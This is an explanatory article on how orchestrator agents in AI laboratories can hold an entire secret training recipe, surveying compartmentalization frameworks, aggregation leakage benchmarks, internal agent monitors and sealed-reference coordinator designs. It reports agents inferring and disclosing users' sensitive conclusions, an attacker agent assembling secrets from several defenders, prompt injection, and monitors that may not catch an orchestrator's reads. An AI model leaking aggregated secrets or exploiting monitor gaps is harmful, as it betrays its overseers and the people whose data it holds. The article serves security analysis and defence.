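# Orchestrator agents as single points of full-recipe exposure in AI research systems

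## Planner agents, workers and the recipes they handle

AI laboratories now hand part of their own research to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools to search files, write code and start experiments. For a large task, a laboratory can run many agents at once and put one in charge, as Anthropic does in the Research feature of its chatbot Claude. The agent in charge, called the orchestrator, divides the task among the other agents, called workers, and receives their results.

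This arrangement creates a security problem when the research is secret. A laboratory can show each worker only the material for its own part, so it loses little if a worker leaks or an intruder manipulates one. The orchestrator is harder to restrict. Because it plans the parts and reads the results, it can end up with the whole secret.

### One request, from plan to result

Suppose a researcher at a fictional laboratory asks its software to train a new language model that matches the current model's test scores with a third less computing. The software starts an agent instance, which is one running copy of a model, and makes it the orchestrator. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that earlier training produced. Many instances can run from the same weights at once. They differ in their context, which is the text each can read while it works: its instructions, the messages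 it receives and the files it opens. Two instances of one model can therefore be equally skilled while only one has a given secret in its context.

The orchestrator's context begins with the request, a description of the laboratory's current training method and a list of tools. The method has five parts. For simplicity, let each be worth the same to a competitor:

- the data mixture, meaning which kinds of text the model trains on and in what proportions;
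- the architecture, or layout of the network;
- the optimizer schedule, which sets how strongly training adjusts the weights at each stage;
- the post-training method, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant;
- the dependency notes, which record which choices work together and why.

The orchestrator starts 64 workers, sixteen each on data, architecture, schedule and post-training. A worker on the optimizer schedule gets a brief of perhaps a page, with a small test model, a range of schedules to try and a limit on computing time. The brief does not describe the new data mixture. The worker runs experiments, reads the scores, adjusts the settings and runs more. It then writes a handover, the text or files that one agent leaves for the next agent or for its planner. Here the handover contains the best schedule, the score it reached and a warning about settings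 that made training break down.

No worker has worked on the dependency notes, because they concern combinations and each worker has changed only one part. The orchestrator reads the 64 handovers and picks three promising candidates each for data, architecture, schedule and post-training, which makes 81 possible combinations. It chooses a dozen of them, and an ordinary program assembles the settings and runs the training jobs. Suppose the scores show that the best schedule improves results with the new architecture but worsens them with the old one. The orchestrator records this, merges the winning choices into one document and returns it to the researcher.

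The integrator is whoever merges the results into a whole. Here the orchestrator does this as well as the planning, though another agent, a program or a person could do the merging instead. By the end, each worker has had at most one of the five new parts in its context, while the orchestrator has had all five and wrote the dependency notes.

The shares are equal only to make counting possible, and real research will not divide so evenly. Four lists of settings without the dependency notes may be worth much less than four fifths of the total, because a competitor would have to rediscover which settings belong together.

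### What a recipe is and why anyone would steal one

The document that the researcher receives is a recipe, meaning the set of techniques, settings and dependencies that someone would need to reproduce a research result such as a trained model. The most detailed work on protecting this sort of knowledge comes from RAND, an American research organization. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader term, "algorithmic insights", for the "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" the efficiency, performance or similar qualities of AI systems. It groups insights by whether they apply before and during the main training, after it, or when the finished model runs. The fictional laboratory's data mixture, architecture and optimizer schedule belong to the first group, and its post-training method belongs to the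 second. The dependency notes count as "design know-how". The definition excludes weights, raw datasets, computing power and general knowledge that is already public.

Much of a recipe's value comes from the search that produced it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods are a year behind would need roughly three times the hardware to keep up, unless it could copy the newer methods.

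The same work cites the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model. The figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware served many purposes, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the cost of developing the recipe. But someone who stole the recipe could avoid paying for the excluded experiments.

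Someone who steals a leading model's weights can run the model at once, without any research, whereas someone who steals a recipe must first train a model, which takes computing power, data and capable engineers. A thief who lacks these might still sell the recipe to someone who has them. But a recipe can be used for several generations of models, while the weights are a single model that will become outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that teaches a model from people's judgments of its answers. A rival that obtained the technique before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

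A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but a training recipe typically exists in code, in internal documents and in the memory of the people who developed it, and each can be stolen in a different way. The size of some insights, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, gives them some protection. But participants in RAND's workshop said that a small idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a casual conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

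Worker agents write their handovers as short technical summaries, which are the best form for passing on a valuable insight. An orchestrator with 64 of these handovers in its context therefore has a condensed version of the research.

Laboratories behave as if such knowledge were worth guarding. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

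### Dividing knowledge among people

The standard defence for a secret of this kind is compartmentalization. An organization splits its sensitive knowledge into compartments and opens each one only to people it has authorized. Someone who leaks one compartment, deliberately or carelessly, cannot give away the others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this their central principle for protecting insights, and they want to reduce both the number of places where insights are kept and the number of individuals with complete knowledge.

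The framework has five cumulative insight security levels (ISLs), each matched to a stronger class of attacker. The levels build on an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | How it divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic security only, such as stronger logins and encrypted disks |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists: one person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know: teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
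| ISL3 | Crime syndicates (about ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million) and insiders | Formal compartments with access lists, codewords and separate nondisclosure agreements; monitoring of what passes between them |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies: about 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Cryptographic barriers between compartments; no single insider can obtain a complete set of insights |
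| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations: about 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Isolated facilities; nobody works in more than one of the top compartments |

The claims are weaker for stronger attackers. An ISL1 system can "likely" stop amateurs, whereas an ISL5 system is described only as one that someone could plausibly claim would stop most top-priority operations. All five levels rest on expert judgment and a literature review. RAND consulted 20 experts, half of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and only one participant had expertise in AI research. The group agreed that compartmentalization is fundamental and that people are among the main risks, through bribery, recruitment or careless talk. It disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity and collaboration.

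Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that the ISL5 rule against working in several top compartments is particularly hard to follow in AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from different areas. They advise organizations to structure the work so that few people need to. This difficulty affects orchestrators directly, because someone must still find out that the new schedule fails with the old architecture, and in the fictional laboratory an agent does that.

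### Where a laboratory's own AI fits in

In a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a laboratory's internal AI tools, such as coding assistants and research automation systems, might reveal compartmentalized information to users who aren't authorized to see it. If a company gives an assistant access to its entire codebase, or trains the assistant on it, an engineer with access to only one part of the code could ask for help and receive a method from another part. This could happen even with every access rule for people in force, because the assistant has broader permissions than any of its users. An attacker with an account on the assistant could extract restricted information deliberately.

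Several measures in the framework address risks of this type. ISL1 calls for private instances when a company tests AI internally. ISL2 adds control over using insights as training data. This matters for agents because a recipe in the training data can end up in the weights, which every instance shares, and limiting context would then achieve little. ISL4 forbids AI coding assistants that run outside the organization's own systems. ISL3 also includes a measure called "just-in-time coalescing of insight data into workloads", which suggests that the pieces of a recipe should come together only when a job needs them. The program that assembles training runs for the fictional laboratory works roughly this way.

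All this concerns what an assistant may pass on to a person or what may leave the building. None of the measures the framework adds for the five levels cover how to split research among agents, or how much of the combined result a coordinating agent may read. Its compartments rely on authorization lists, nondisclosure agreements and awareness training, all meant for employees. A laboratory could easily extend the lists to agent instances, and software may well enforce them more strictly than people do. The nondisclosure agreements have no obvious counterpart for agents. If an organization interpreted the ISL4 aim that no single insider obtains everything as a rule about staff, it could meet that aim while one orchestrator instance read every compartment's handovers. That interpretation would defeat the purpose of the rule, but the benchmarks do not explicitly exclude it.

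This may be partly because RAND's experts met in May 2025, when agents played a much smaller part in AI research than they do now.

### How much research agents already do

In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of its own work, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to show the public how much of AI research AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), published on the technology site Engadget. The share was under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 that also details the method.

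The estimate uses a scale of automation from the research organization Epoch AI, with levels for no AI involvement, assistance, collaboration, leadership and full autonomy. At the leadership level, AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude was rated at collaboration or higher for over 90% of the work and at full autonomy for none of it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including work logs and messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

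The company used its own model to grade its model's contribution, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. The direction of change seems much more certain, because even a fairly large grading error would not account for a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. METR's outside assessment points the same way, although it measured something else. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI accounted for much of the gain.

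More than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time as of August, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. A group of 65 is small by comparison. IT之家 reported that in August, an Anthropic monitor that checks actions before they happen examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to a person. The first monitor looks for dangerous actions, so it would presumably not block an orchestrator that opens 64 handovers as part of its assigned job.

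Agents at Anthropic also direct other agents. Today's agents can run code themselves and "delegate hours of work to other agents", according to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. A count of agents does not show how many of them coordinate others or how much of a recipe each one can read.

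## What it means for one agent to be exposed to the full recipe

To compare ways of organizing research agents, a laboratory needs to know how much of a recipe each agent could give away. An instance has full-recipe exposure if someone could reconstruct the whole recipe from its context, even if the instance never wrote the recipe down. An intruder who copies that context can reconstruct the recipe later, with better tools and more time.

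### What counts as exposure

An agent's exposure depends on what it has opened, not on everything it has permission to open. If the orchestrator in the fictional laboratory has permission to open all 64 handovers but has opened only ten, its exposure comes from those ten. Access rights still matter because they determine how far exposure could grow. An intruder who takes control of the instance can make it open the other 54.

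An instance can also infer a secret that no one has told it. Suppose no message to the orchestrator describes the new data mixture, but a worker on architecture reports that most of its test files were long computer programs, and a worker on post-training notes that the raw model already writes code unusually well. Anyone who reads both remarks could make a fair guess at the mixture, and a list of what the orchestrator has been told would not include that guess.

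Exposure covers only what an agent's context adds, so it excludes knowledge from training, which even an instance with an empty context has. Most of that knowledge is public, though it can include parts of a recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them, a leak that a laboratory has to deal with separately.

Information theory can make this exact. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and one bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely options. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use it to measure leakage from a chain of agents: how much someone who sees only the final output could infer about the private data each agent used, even if no agent disclosed any of it.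 They did not study recipes, but the same idea gives an instance's share of a recipe:

E = I(R; C | B) / H(R | B)

R is the recipe, C is the context and B is the model's general knowledge from training. The denominator is how uncertain someone with only B is about the recipe, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty the context removes. E is 0 when the context adds nothing and 1 at full-recipe exposure. No laboratory could calculate E precisely for a real recipe. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri needed extra neural networks even to estimate mutual information on benchmark tasks. But the formula helps where counting parts gives a poor answer.

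### Exposure, failure and control

In engineering, a single point of failure is a component whose failure stops the whole system. A single point of control can direct the rest of the system on its own, and a single point of exposure holds enough information to reveal the whole secret. The orchestrator in the fictional laboratory is all three, so the concepts are easy to confuse.

A component can be a point of exposure, a point of failure, or a point of control without being the other two. An agent that reads every handover to write a monthly summary for managers is only a point of exposure, since it gives no orders and research continues if it crashes. A storage server that holds the only copies of the handovers, encrypted and without the keys, is only a point of failure. Its loss would stop the project, but a thief could not read its contents, and it gives no orders. An agent that monitors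 spending and can cancel any experiment is only a point of control, provided that it sees only job numbers and costs and that experiments continue while it is offline.

A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse or leave it unchanged. If the laboratory keeps a standby orchestrator with the same context, the project survives a crash, but two instances can now leak the recipe. If the laboratory requires a person to approve every experiment, the orchestrator loses control, but its context contains as much of the recipe as before.

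### Peak exposure and exposure count

Two numbers describe how exposure is spread across a group of agents. Peak exposure is the largest share of the recipe that any one instance could reconstruct. Exposure count is the number of instances whose share is above a stated threshold.

Each part of the five-part recipe counts for 20%. The table compares the original arrangement with three variations in the worst case, where every worker holds all of the part it worked on.

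| Arrangement | Peak exposure | Instances above 50% | Instances above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator and 64 workers | 100% | 1 | 65 |
| The same, with a standby orchestrator that reads everything | 100% | 2 | 66 |
| Every worker also reads all the handovers and the final document | 100% | 65 | 65 |
| The orchestrator never learns the post-training method | at most 80% | 1 | 65 |

Peak exposure is the same in the first three rows, although an intruder would have 65 chances to steal the whole recipe in the third row and only one in the first. The count at 50% is the same in the first and last rows, although the most that one breach could reveal is lower in the last. A laboratory therefore needs both numbers, and it has to state the threshold because the count is meaningless without it. Both numbers also measure each instance separately, so integrators that take turns might each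 score low even if the files they pass on add up to the recipe.

### Hard cases

An agent that knows four of a recipe's five parts may be able to guess the fifth. Suppose it lacks the post-training method, and an outsider with the same general knowledge would find 16 methods equally plausible, which is four bits of uncertainty. If the four known parts rule out all but two methods, one bit remains. The agent then has three quarters of the missing part, and its exposure is 95% rather than 80%. Even 95% understates the danger if a thief could easily test both remaining methods, so any claim about what someone "could reconstruct" needs a limit on testing, such as no more than ten training runs. If outsiders could guess the method without seeing the other parts, it was hardly secret and should count for little in anyone's exposure.

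An agent that knows every part except the dependency notes scores 80% if each part has equal weight. This figure could be far too low or far too high. If the agent has the final choice for each part, a thief can copy them and train the same model. The notes would matter mainly for the next model, because they show which other choices must change when one does. But if the agent has only the orchestrator's shortlists, there are 81 possible combinations. A thief who tried them in random order, and knew what score to aim for, would need 41 training runs on average to find the best one, which could be prohibitively expensive for a large model.

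An agent that holds only records of failed experiments has none of the recipe in the ordinary sense, but those failures narrow the search. If there were 16 possible schedules and the agent has records of 12 that failed, four remain, so it has two of the four bits needed to identify the right one, or half of that part of the recipe. Real searches are rarely this simple, and when the possibilities are practically endless, a few hundred failures rule out a tiny fraction of them and measured exposure is close to zero. A rival might still pay well for the list, because it could skip those experiments. Exposure measures how much of the answer someone could reconstruct, not the money saved, so a laboratory worried about exposing its failures should track them separately.

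### Harmless pieces that become sensitive together

The orchestrator inferred its dependency notes from handovers that did not contain them. Security specialists call this aggregation, which means combining pieces that reveal little individually into something sensitive. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, relate it to the "mosaic effect" in intelligence work and state three conditions: the conclusion is sensitive, no single piece supports it, and some combination of two or more pieces does.

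In one example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. Although nobody has attacked the assistant or asked it to draw this conclusion, it concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and puts this in a report that goes to the employee's manager.

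Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 synthetic tasks of this kind and gave them to six models. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Leakage was above 86% in each of five subject areas, including proprietary and confidential information. It rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two pieces to 93.4% when it depended on five, so splitting a secret into more pieces did not protect it once one agent had collected them all. Instructions to reveal only what the task required reduced leakage somewhat, and the best of them, combined with step-by-step reasoning, brought it down to 69.8%.

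These rates show how often an agent volunteered the conclusion. Exposure would be higher, because an agent that had collected the right pieces could have supported the conclusion without mentioning it. In runs with reasoning switched on, 11% of outputs contained the conclusion in the reasoning text but not in the final answer. That text can be part of an instance's context, so a laboratory that checks only what an orchestrator sends out would miss it. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark by El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, covers groups in which a coordinator directs workers, and it records the agents' shared memory and their messages to each other as well as the final output. Audits of the final output alone missed most of the privacy violations.

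A laboratory might respond by limiting what each agent reveals. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri show that such limits can guarantee little when agents work in a chain. If each agent's output reveals at most ε bits about that agent's own secret, and the secrets are independent, the final output of N agents reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε bits about all of them. Each new agent can double the earlier total and add its own share, so the bound for five agents is 31ε bits. Actual leakage may be much lower, though it grew with chain length in their experiments. The fictional laboratory's workers work in parallel, so the doubling does not apply to them. But their orchestrator reads all 64 handovers, and small amounts from each can still add up to a lot.

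Ordinary permissions do not solve this either. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that handle data, compares nine kinds of protection against six kinds of disclosure. It rates access control as mature but finds that it does not address leakage from combining data. Access control checks each file when an agent opens it, and an orchestrator could pass that check 64 times in a row. The survey recommends information-flow control, which labels data and keeps those labels as agents combine it. In the fictional laboratory, such a system could detect that one context now had labels from every part of the recipe. However, the survey classes information-flow control as an emerging technique for agents.

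### An experiment with divided tables

In the expense-report tests, one agent received every piece in the normal course of its work. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studied an agent that has to get the pieces from others. Each of several defending agents held a different table, such as one matching employee numbers to names or one matching them to payments. No table was sensitive alone. An attacking agent questioned the defenders one at a time and tried to join the answers. In one scenario, it worked out which employee had flown to Honolulu at the company's expense and who had approved the trip.

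The attacker received a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask for, so it could fail only at collecting or combining the answers. The 119 scenarios covered both sensitive and harmless combinations. The attacker always ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, while the defenders ran on one of three models.

Patil and colleagues proposed two defences. In the theory-of-mind defence, each defender gets a list of sensitive combinations and the history of the attacker's questions, estimates what the attacker already knows, and refuses if the next answer would help complete a combination. In the consensus defence, the defenders pool their records of questions and answers and vote, and a single vote against blocks a reply. The table compares both with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, and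 the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios that succeeded.

| Defending model | Ordinary reasoning | Theory of mind | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1 / 68.9 | 88.8 / 57.1 | 86.5 / 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1 / 65.9 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 89.9 / 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 / 63.6 | 94.2 / 61.6 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

The theory-of-mind defence lowered Qwen's rate of harmless successes by about 12 percentage points and Gemini's by 13, but GPT-5's by only two. The consensus defence appears not to reduce harmless successes compared with ordinary reasoning, but it does compared with the best of the simpler methods. With those methods, Qwen completed 76.4% of harmless tasks when it had only the list of sensitive combinations, and Gemini completed 73.9% with the list and the question history. On a stricter test that required defenders to block the sensitive request and also allow its harmless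 counterpart, the best result was 61.8%.

A more basic problem with these defences in a research laboratory is that a legitimate orchestrator asks the same questions as a thief. It needs the best schedule, the best architecture and the scores for the two together, so a defender that refuses to complete the combination stops the research. The defences would be better suited to stopping a worker that starts collecting other workers' results without a reason. Even then, the consensus method increases every defender's exposure, because each one can read the answers the others have already given.

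The three models are also more than a year old. GPT-5 did much better than the other two without any special defence, so current models may well be better at noticing a suspicious series of questions. They would probably also be better attackers, but Patil and colleagues did not vary the attacker.

### When a collection is secret and its items are not

The US government has dealt with aggregation in its rules on classified information since at least the 1950s, and its answer has changed. *Security Classification of Information*, a manual by Quist (1993), a classification officer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, covers the dispute in the chapter *Classification of Compilations of Information*. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission told its staff that a compilation of unclassified information is itself unclassified, so if a subject as a whole was secret, at least some of the individual facts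 had to be secret too. The Department of Energy later stated the same principle as a ban on dividing secret information so finely that every piece is unclassified.

The commission qualified its rule within a year, warning in 1959 that a collection of apparently unclassified data could reveal a secret by linking technical facts to a particular program or by showing a total. For example, a full set of shipping records may reveal how much material a plant produces, even though a single record reveals little. The commission's remedy was to classify enough individual records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

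Quist's chapter defends the strict rule. If the items are unclassified, an adversary can collect them too, so classifying the government's own collection protects nothing and makes people take other classification markings less seriously. Deciding where to draw the line is also a problem. Quist takes up a colleague's question about what to do with a list of 23 missile silo locations, or of 499, when the location of one silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified.

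Officials may now classify a compilation of unclassified items, which the 1958 guidance ruled out. Under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The number of items does not decide whether a compilation qualifies.

An orchestrator's final document would easily pass this test, because no single handover shows that the new schedule fails with the old architecture. It would probably satisfy Quist too, since the strict rule covers only compilations to which the compiler has added nothing of substance, and the dependency notes are a substantive addition. Quist points out that trade secret law similarly protects a combination of publicly known parts if the combination is unique and gives a competitive advantage. The argument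 that an adversary could collect the pieces anyway is also weaker here, since the laboratory doesn't publish its handovers. The silo puzzle is harder to dismiss. It applies to any exposure count, because an instance just under the threshold is about as dangerous as one just over it.

### The arithmetic of copying and splitting

Suppose k instances each hold the whole recipe and an intruder breaches each one independently with probability p. Breaching any one of them exposes the whole recipe, so the chance of losing it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If the laboratory instead splits the recipe among m instances so that an intruder needs every part, the intruder must breach all m, which has probability pᵐ.

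This example assumes four instances, each with an independent 1% chance (p = 0.01) of leaking what it holds, and ignores the dependency notes. If all four hold the full recipe, the chance of losing all of it is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If each holds a different part, that chance is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. The chance that at least one part leaks is still about 3.9%, so splitting protects the whole recipe but doesn't make a partial leak less likely.

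Assigning sixteen workers to each part weakens this protection considerably. The chance that at least one of the sixteen leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The chance that all four parts leak is then about one in 2,000, compared with one in 100 million for a single worker on each part.

Both formulas assume independent breaches. A common-cause compromise, which is a realistic danger when instances share weights, storage or logs, reaches many of them at once. If such an event has probability c and exposes everything, the chance of full exposure of a split recipe becomes c + (1 − c)pᵐ. The table uses c = 0.5%.

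| Who holds the recipe | Independent breaches only | With a 0.5% common-cause risk |
|---|---|---|
| One instance holds everything | 1% | 1.5% |
| Four instances each hold everything | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| Four instances each hold one part | 0.000001% | 0.500001% |
| Four instances each hold one part, and an orchestrator holds everything | 1.000001% | 1.5% |

Splitting the recipe makes full loss a million times less likely than leaving it with one instance if the common cause is absent, but only three times less likely if it is present. An orchestrator that holds the whole recipe removes even that gain, because a thief can ignore the workers and target the orchestrator.

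The 1% and 0.5% figures are invented, and nobody has published breach rates for research agents. But the common cause would account for most of the total risk at almost any plausible values, because pᵐ shrinks so quickly as m grows. Cutting the common-cause risk from 0.5% to 0.25% would halve the total risk to the split recipe, whereas splitting the recipe among eight instances instead of four would lower the total by less than a millionth of a percentage point.

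## Whether an orchestrator must see everything it coordinates

In the fictional laboratory, the orchestrator holds the whole recipe because of how it does its job: it plans the parts, reads the 64 handovers and writes the final document. If every orchestrator had to work this way, a laboratory could not let an agent coordinate secret research without exposing the full recipe to it. The argument that every orchestrator does have to work this way goes roughly as follows:

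1. To divide research into parts, an agent must know the goal and what the parts are.
2. To merge the results, it must read them.
3. Research changes course, so the results must shape the next plan, and the plan must shape how the agent merges the next results.
4. One agent does all of this in one context.
5. That agent therefore holds the recipe.

The first four statements are true of the fictional orchestrator. The conclusion applies to orchestrators in general only if one that worked differently would do the job much worse.

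### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's Research feature is the usual example of one agent that plans, delegates and merges the results. The blog post *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025) quotes much of the company's June 2025 account of how it works. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan to an external memory, because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The lead agent then starts three to five subagents, which search the web in parallel, each in its own context, and condense what they find for the lead agent.

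According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary of the design, subagents keep some material out of the lead agent's context by writing their output to external storage and sending back a short reference. This saves tokens and avoids losing details when agents copy long texts, but it hides nothing from the lead agent, which could open the files. The lead agent also has to write the final report. The notes in *anthropic cookbook research agent prompts* quote a rule from Anthropic's published instructions that it must never create a subagent to do this. A separate agent adds only the citations.

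In Anthropic's internal tests, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

This is good evidence for dividing the work, but weak evidence that the lead agent must read everything. Anthropic compared a team with a single agent, and in both cases one agent read all the findings that went into the answer, so the comparison did not test a lead agent that read less. The team probably also processed far more text. By Anthropic's figures, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that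 the number of tokens explained about 80% of the differences in performance.

Anthropic's Research is a web search product, which does different work from a laboratory's training research. Its subagents mostly collect public pages, so Anthropic had little reason to hide those pages from the lead agent. The rule about the final report presumably exists because one author who has read all the findings writes a better answer. A laboratory with a secret recipe might accept a slightly worse report to reduce the recipe's exposure.

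### What a planner has to know

Anthropic's experience supports the claim that a planner must know the parts. Each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. According to UT Austin slides on the same system, vague requests led subagents to duplicate searches and leave gaps. A worker in the fictional laboratory that was told only to improve the schedule might likewise use its computing allocation on settings that fifteen other workers were already testing.

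However, an orchestrator can know what the parts of a training method are without knowing what they contain. The main parts, such as the data mixture, architecture and optimizer schedule, are public knowledge, as are the usual ways of testing them. An orchestrator could write sixteen useful briefs on schedules from its general knowledge and the name of a test model it had never opened. Exposure excludes general knowledge, so writing these briefs would add almost nothing to the orchestrator's exposure.

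The second round of briefs is harder. Suppose the first results show that the new architecture becomes unstable early in training. The next brief for a schedule worker should mention this instability, so the orchestrator has to know about it. A planner's exposure therefore depends on how much each new plan relies on earlier results.

The claim that one agent does everything in one context is the easiest to challenge, because Anthropic has since built a product that works differently. *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describes a system in which Claude writes a short program and other software runs it. The program starts the subagents, controls what runs next and stores the results in its own variables. As a result, "Claude's context holds only the final answer", whereas ordinary subagents return every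 result to that context. Anthropic designed workflows for scale, and each can run dozens to hundreds of agents, compared with a few delegated tasks at a time for ordinary subagents.

One built-in workflow researches the web by searching from several angles, checking the sources against each other, voting on each claim and removing the claims that fail. The instance that started it receives the finished report but none of the intermediate findings.

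A laboratory would have to change this design before relying on it for secrecy. In the fictional laboratory the final answer is the recipe, so the program would have to send it directly to the researcher instead of returning it to the instance that made the plan. Many workflows also end with an agent that reads all the results. In one of Anthropic's examples, a separate reviewer examines each changed file, and a single agent then ranks and merges their findings. That agent would have the same exposure as an orchestrator. Still, workflows show that planning and merging can take place in separate contexts. Planning itself can also be split, as the software company Cursor has done with planners that start further planners.

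### Routing results without reading them

Security researchers have designed coordinators that use sealed references, labels that let a coordinator pass on a result without seeing its contents.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a system with two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model makes the plan and can use tools. The quarantined model reads text from outside and has no tools. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works like this:

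1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which replies with an instruction to fetch the email and call it $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller inserts the real text, sends it to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. It tells the privileged model only that the summary is finished.
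5. The privileged model gives an instruction to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the user the text.

The privileged model has coordinated the whole job without reading the email or the summary. The fictional laboratory could use the same method. Storage software would file each handover under a label, such as S3 for a schedule and A2 for an architecture. The orchestrator could then order a training run that combined S3 with A2 without learning what either one contained.

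In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea into a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it fixes a flaw in the two-model design. If a user asks that earlier design to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder, the privileged model never sees the address, so it can't notice if an attacker has planted a false one. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder. An interpreter runs the program and records which sources each value came from. It can also tag each value with who may read it, and it checks these tags before an action goes ahead. In a laboratory, such tags could stop a program from sending a schedule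 handover to an architecture worker.

Willison and the CaMeL team wanted to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an agent will follow them. Keeping information secret from the planner was not their goal, though Willison mentions privacy as a bonus, since the company supplying the planning model would never see the user's private data. The main purpose affects what these systems hide. FIDES, a related planner that Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), can label data as untrusted, confidential or both, but in their tests it hid data from the planner only when the data was untrusted. A laboratory trusts its own workers' handovers and wants to keep them secret, so a planner set up as in those tests would have access to all 64 handovers.

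The two purposes also differ once a planner opens a sealed result. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that must stop and plan before it opens a hidden variable, because opening one permanently marks its context as tainted. The system can then limit what the agent may do next, which is often enough to stop an injected instruction but does not protect a secret, because the planner has already seen the result.

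Finally, even with sealed references, some instance still has to read the handovers. If the laboratory wants to know whether S3 is compatible with A2, a quarantined instance has to read both. The laboratory can start a new instance for each such question so that none reads more than a few handovers.

### How much a planner loses when it cannot look

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether the planner needs to see the data. Let T(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data is d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

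⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

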